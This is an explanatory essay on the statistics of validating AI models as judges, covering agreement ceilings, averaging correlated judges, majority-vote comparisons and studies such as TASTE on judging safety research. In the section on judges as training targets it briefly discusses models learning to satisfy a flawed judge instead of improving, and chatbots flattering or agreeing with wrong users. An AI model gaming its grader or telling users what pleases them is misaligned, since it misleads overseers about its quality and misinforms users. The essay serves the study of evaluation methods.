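A model's correlation with experts is hard to interpret without knowing this ceiling. Some of the rating schemes in Lin and colleagues' data correlated with each other at only 0.32, which would put the ceiling at 0.57. A model that correlated at 0.50 with one of those schemes would be close to the maximum, but 0.50 would be poor where experts correlate at 0.9. However, the formula treats all disagreement between experts as random error. If two schemes correlate weakly because they define credibility differently, a model that follows one scheme's definition can exceed the ceiling for that scheme.

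Disagreement among human raters sometimes explains almost none of a model judge's failure to match them. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people and two small open models score 300 answers from GPT-2, an early language model, on a scale from 0 to 100. The people's scores correlated with one another at 0.97 on average, so a perfect judge's scores could have correlated with any one person's at about 0.98. Llama 3 8B's scores correlated with the people's average score at 0.28, and Qwen2.5 7B's at 0.34.

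Both judges were also very consistent. When scoring the same answer three times, Llama gave identical scores in 97 percent of cases and Qwen in 92 percent. On average, Llama scored answers 23 points higher than people did. Subtracting 23 points from every score would correct its leniency but leave the correlation at 0.28, because Llama also ranked the answers differently than people did. Both models date from 2024 and are very small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about today's best judges.

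When experts share a bias, a model has to reproduce that bias to reach the highest possible agreement with them. Suppose that 50 percent of the variation in each expert's scores comes from true quality, 20 percent from a bias that all the experts share and 30 percent from random error. Any two experts' scores then correlate at 0.7. A model that reproduces both the quality and the bias correlates at 0.84 with each expert, while a model that scores true quality perfectly correlates at only √0.5, or 0.71. Anyone choosing a judge by its agreement with these experts would pick the biased model.

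### Why averaging similar models gains little

If one model is an unreliable judge, a natural response is to average several. This works well for raters whose errors are unrelated. If each of $n$ models correlates at $r_e$ with the experts and at $r_m$ with every other model, their average correlates with the experts at

$$r_n = \frac{r_e}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1 + (n-1)\,r_m}{n}}}$$

In Yang and Menczer's study of news sites, $r_e$ averaged 0.50 and $r_m$ averaged 0.79. The table compares such models with models that have nothing in common beyond their agreement with the experts, and so correlate with each other at only 0.25:

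| Models averaged | Models correlate at 0.79 | Models correlate at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| No limit | 0.56 | 1.00 |

Averaging the ratings of nine of these models raises their correlation with the expert rating from 0.50 to 0.55, and adding more such models would not raise it above 0.56. Averaging does not remove the errors that models share, and these models' ratings still correlate at about 0.72 after controlling for the expert rating. The nine together are therefore only as informative as about 1.3 raters with unrelated errors.

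The calculation assumes that every model has the same correlation with the experts and that every pair of models has the same correlation with each other, although both varied in the study. It also treats rank correlations as correlations between ordinary scores, which is only approximately right. Still, GPT-4o alone reached 0.55, so averaging all nine models would probably have gained little over using the best one.

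Adding one rater who makes different errors can help more than adding many similar raters. By the same formula, averaging a model's ratings with those of a second rater who is no more accurate, but whose errors are unrelated to the model's, raises the correlation from 0.50 to 0.63. The second rater could be a person, or a program that checks whether a site publishes corrections. Assigning a model different political roles also adds some variety, which may be why averaging over roles brought Yang and Menczer's models closer to the experts.

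Running the same model several times helps least. Averaging three runs of Tiwari's Llama judge would change almost nothing, because the three scores were nearly always identical.

### Why a judge can match the majority better than people match each other

Studies often validate a model as a judge by showing that it agrees with people at least as well as people agree with each other. This comparison unfairly favors the model if its agreement is measured against the majority vote of several people while human agreement is measured between individuals, because a majority makes fewer mistakes than any one person in it.

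Suppose five people each label answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and each is right 80 percent of the time, with independent mistakes. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of the time. The majority of all five is right 94 percent of the time. A judge that is right only 75 percent of the time, and so is worse than every person on the panel, agrees with the majority on

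$$0.75 \times 0.94 + 0.25 \times 0.06 = 72 \text{ percent}$$

of the answers. Its 72 percent looks better than the people's 68 percent only because it has a more accurate reference.

Ortu and colleagues' validation has this problem. Five people labeled 30 of the answers about history, and their agreement with each other was 0.56 on Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa that is less sensitive to one label being very common. Agreement between the three judges' majority label and the five people's majority label was 0.72. Ortu and colleagues conclude that the judges are at least as consistent as human annotators and can be used in their place.

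But the 0.72 compares the judges' majority label with the people's majority label, while the 0.56 compares individual people. The three judges agreed with each other at 0.66, which is a fairer comparison with 0.56. Even so, the 0.66 covers far more answers than the 30 that people labeled, and it measures only consistency. To test whether the judges were as good as people, the team could have compared each person with the majority of the other four, and each judge with those same majorities. The sample is also small, so the reported accuracy of 86.2 percent, which would correspond to 25 correct labels out of 29, has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 69 to 94 percent. No professional historians took part, so even a perfect match would show only that the judges label history the way nonspecialists do.

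Similar kappas can also come from different mistakes. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied what 14 chatbots do when a user disputes their answer. Llama 3.3 70B, the judge, labeled each reply by whether the chatbot maintained its claim, softened it, dropped it or replaced it with another. The judge's kappa with an expert was 0.52, compared with 0.54 between two experts. Alnasser and colleagues take this as a sign that the distinctions are hard for anyone to make.

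Even on replies where both experts chose the same label for what the chatbot did with its claim, the judge matched them only 44.9 percent of the time. On the other three properties, such as whether the chatbot referred the user to another authority, it matched the experts' shared label 84 to 96 percent of the time. When the researchers combined "maintained" with "softened" and "dropped" with "replaced," the judge matched 85.2 percent of the shared labels. It is therefore reasonably reliable at judging whether a chatbot gave up its claim, but not how far the chatbot revised it.

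The two kappas also cover different sets of replies. The judge's covers 320, and the experts' covers 100 of those. The experts agreed on 69 of the 100, and the judge matched them on 44.9 percent of those 69, or 31. Even if the judge had matched the first expert on all 31 replies where the experts disagreed, it would have matched that expert on only 62 of the 100. It matched the first expert on 70.9 percent of all 320 replies, so it must have done much better on the other 220. Unless the smaller sample was unusually hard for the judge, one of the published figures may be wrong.

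A model judge that counts factual errors well could still be poor at detecting slant. Bavaresco (2025) found that model judges were reliable on some language tasks, but that their agreement with people varied a lot with the property judged, the raters' expertise and whether a person or a model had written the text.

### Validating a judge when several ratings are defensible

For many items there is no single right answer to compare with, but researchers can still ask whether a judge could replace one member of a panel. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) uses such a comparison for 70 scientific research proposals. It compares four models' scores with those of a human panel, and takes the agreement between individual reviewers and the panel as the standard. A reviewer who belongs to the panel partly agrees with it by definition, so a strict version leaves each reviewer out in turn:

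1. Set aside one expert's ratings.
2. Measure how closely that expert matches the remaining experts.
3. Measure how closely the judge matches the same remaining experts on the same items.
4. Repeat this for every expert, and count how often the judge does at least as well.

A judge that does as well as most of the experts could take one expert's place without lowering the panel's agreement. Developers might accept a judge that does slightly worse, because it costs less than an expert. Comparing the judge with the experts can't detect a bias that it shares with the whole panel.

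Another method is to ask raters to mark every label they would accept, rather than just one. Suppose ten editors each give a newspaper column one label and split evenly between "center" and "center left." They may all consider both labels defensible, or half may be sure that the other half is wrong. Asking for every acceptable label lets researchers tell these cases apart and count the judge as wrong only when it chooses a label that few editors accept. The drawback is that a judge could do well by always choosing a safe middle label.

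Testing a judge on edited texts doesn't require experts to agree on the right score. Two editors who disagree about an article's slant can still agree that removing the other side's reply made it more slanted. Researchers can then test whether the judge's score moves in the right direction, much as Chen and colleagues did with scientific claims.

If experts really do disagree, a single score hides it. An article that five raters all score 3 has the same average as one they score 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, but only the second is controversial. Reporting the spread would help an editor decide which articles need a second look. A model used as a judge could also predict the spread, for instance that 60 percent of readers would call an article left-leaning and 40 percent neutral. Researchers could then compare its prediction with the actual shares, not just with the majority label.

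Measuring the spread of ratings well takes more raters. With four raters, an estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 40 percent, and with 20 raters by about 16 percent. Someone who has to decide whether to label a site unreliable still needs a cut-off. Readers also need to know what caused a wide spread, since raters may have made random mistakes or used different definitions.

Reporting the spread of several models' ratings to save money can badly mislead readers about the uncertainty in the experts' score. With the correlations from Yang and Menczer's study, models' ratings of the same site would typically vary by about 0.46 standard deviations (the square root of 1 − 0.79), but even the average of nine models would leave an uncertainty of about 0.83 standard deviations in the experts' score. A reader who took the models' spread for a margin of error would underestimate the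 uncertainty by nearly half.

### When a judge's scores become a training target

Developers also use judges to train models. The model produces several answers, the judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Any flaw in the judge affects what the model learns.

When a developer uses an imperfect judge to pick the best of many answers, the judge's scores overstate the improvement. Suppose the scores correlate at 0.5 with true quality, both follow a bell curve, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring of 100 answers. On average, that answer's score will be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, but its true quality will be only half that, 1.25 standard deviations above the mean. Training a model on the judge's scores can widen this gap, because the model may learn to write answers unlike any that researchers used to validate the judge. On such answers the correlation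 could be much lower, or even negative.

The four kinds of disagreement affect training differently. Strictness matters little if training compares answers to the same prompt, since a harsh judge lowers all of their scores. Random errors mostly slow learning, because they favor different answers each time. But the model will learn the judge's definition and any bias that consistently favors one kind of answer. For example, GPT-5 considered polite non-answers fair in Anthropic's test, so a model trained with a judge like that would learn to give more of them.

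Clark (2026), in *Import AI 469*, describes how the developers of Faraday, an agent that replicates research results, had Claude Opus 4.7 write a grading rubric for each task. A second model graded Faraday's work and decided how much credit each step deserved, and the developers used these grades to train Faraday. It then outperformed standard versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73 percent of machine-learning tasks like those in its training and on 60 percent of science tasks from outside it, "according to our rubric-based judge." The gain on unfamiliar tasks is good evidence that Faraday did not just memorize its training tasks, but weaker evidence that it does better research, because an agent that had learned to produce what this kind of judge rewards could also score well on new tasks. Human experts could check whether the research is better by grading a sample without knowing which system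 produced it.

Using people instead of a model as judges doesn't remove the problem. Chatbots tend to agree with their users even when the users are wrong, and Alnasser and colleagues cite research that traces this partly to training on human ratings that favored agreeable answers.

Developers can protect an evaluation by keeping part of it private. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for example by flattering users or claiming to have feelings. The researchers published the opening messages in May 2026 but withheld a set of longer conversations. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, both released that September, had the lowest violation rates on both sets, so their developers had not merely tuned them to the public messages.

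The private set can't rule out that models have learned to satisfy the judge, since it tests the same rules. Huang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as the main judge but also tried GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The three judges ranked the 26 models almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.96, so the order probably doesn't come from a quirk of one judge, though all three could make the same errors. Regular human ratings during training would give the clearest warning. If the judge's scores kept rising while people's ratings stayed flat, the model would probably be learning the judge's errors.

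### Judging AI safety research

AI companies hope that models will eventually do much of the research on keeping AI safe, which would require them to recognize good research ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do this. Ten safety researchers rated 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

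At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, barely more than the 50 percent expected from guessing. A version of the agreement ceiling for two-way choices shows how little such labels can reveal. If each researcher picks the better proposal with probability $a$, and their mistakes are independent, two of them agree with probability

$$p = a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

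With $p$ = 0.53, $a$ is about 0.62, so even a perfect judge would match only 62 percent of one researcher's choices.

Baig and colleagues looked for clearer cases. When a researcher felt strongly confident in a choice after discussing it with a partner, researchers from the other pair agreed with it 68 percent of the time. Because they were not in the same discussion, partners persuading each other could not have produced the gain. Agreement over all the choices fell from 53 to 49 percent after discussion. The benefit appeared only among the confident choices, of which there were just 65.

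The final test has 92 pairs, each with a confident choice and scores that differ by at least two points. Estimated human agreement is 77 percent. By the formula above, a perfect judge would match about 87 percent of the labels, or more if the confident choices are more accurate than the ratings used to check them. Differences in strictness between researchers probably lower the 77 percent somewhat, because the estimate often compares one researcher's score for the first proposal with another's for the second. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 percent.

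Recordings of the discussions suggest why the researchers disagreed:

- misreading or confusing text: 23 percent
- different standards, such as how much novelty should count: 26 percent
- different knowledge or expectations, such as how well a technique would work in new situations: 32 percent
- other reasons: 19 percent

More raters would help with the first group, and a clearer rubric would help with the second. The third group is harder to resolve without doing the research.

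The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60 percent of the labels, with a margin of error of about ten points. It matched only 48 percent with little reasoning, so more reasoning seems to have helped. Most other models scored close to chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents. General progress in AI has therefore not brought steady progress on this test.

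Part of the gap comes from a difference in definitions. Under the rubric, researchers and models were not supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. The models often focused on this anyway when comparing two proposals written for the same question. Fable 5 matched 69 percent of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall rate was 60 percent, which implies that it matched only about a quarter of the labels on the 18 same-question pairs, far fewer than it would have by guessing. When Baig and colleagues hid the question instead of relying on the instruction to ignore it, models did 17 points better on those 18 pairs.

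The human judgments used as the standard have limits too. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The ten researchers also came from two organizations, so they may share views about which research is worthwhile. The test would count a model as wrong for disagreeing with them even if the model was right.

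Measuring results avoids this problem where results are available. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a model receives a fixed research problem, designs experiments and draws conclusions from them, while a separate program writes the code. The test measures how much computing power the model needs to reach a given score. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is compatible with the poor results on TASTE, because choosing experiments for a problem with a measurable score is a different skill from deciding which problems matter.

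Someone could also test proposals by carrying them out. Baig and colleagues modeled their proposals on human-written ones that allow for four months' work by one or two researchers and $15,000 a month for computing. Carrying out both proposals in ten of the pairs would therefore occupy 20 to 40 researchers for four months and cost up to $1.2 million for computing. Ten pairs would be too few to rank the models, but they could show whether the proposals that researchers confidently chose tend to lead to better research.
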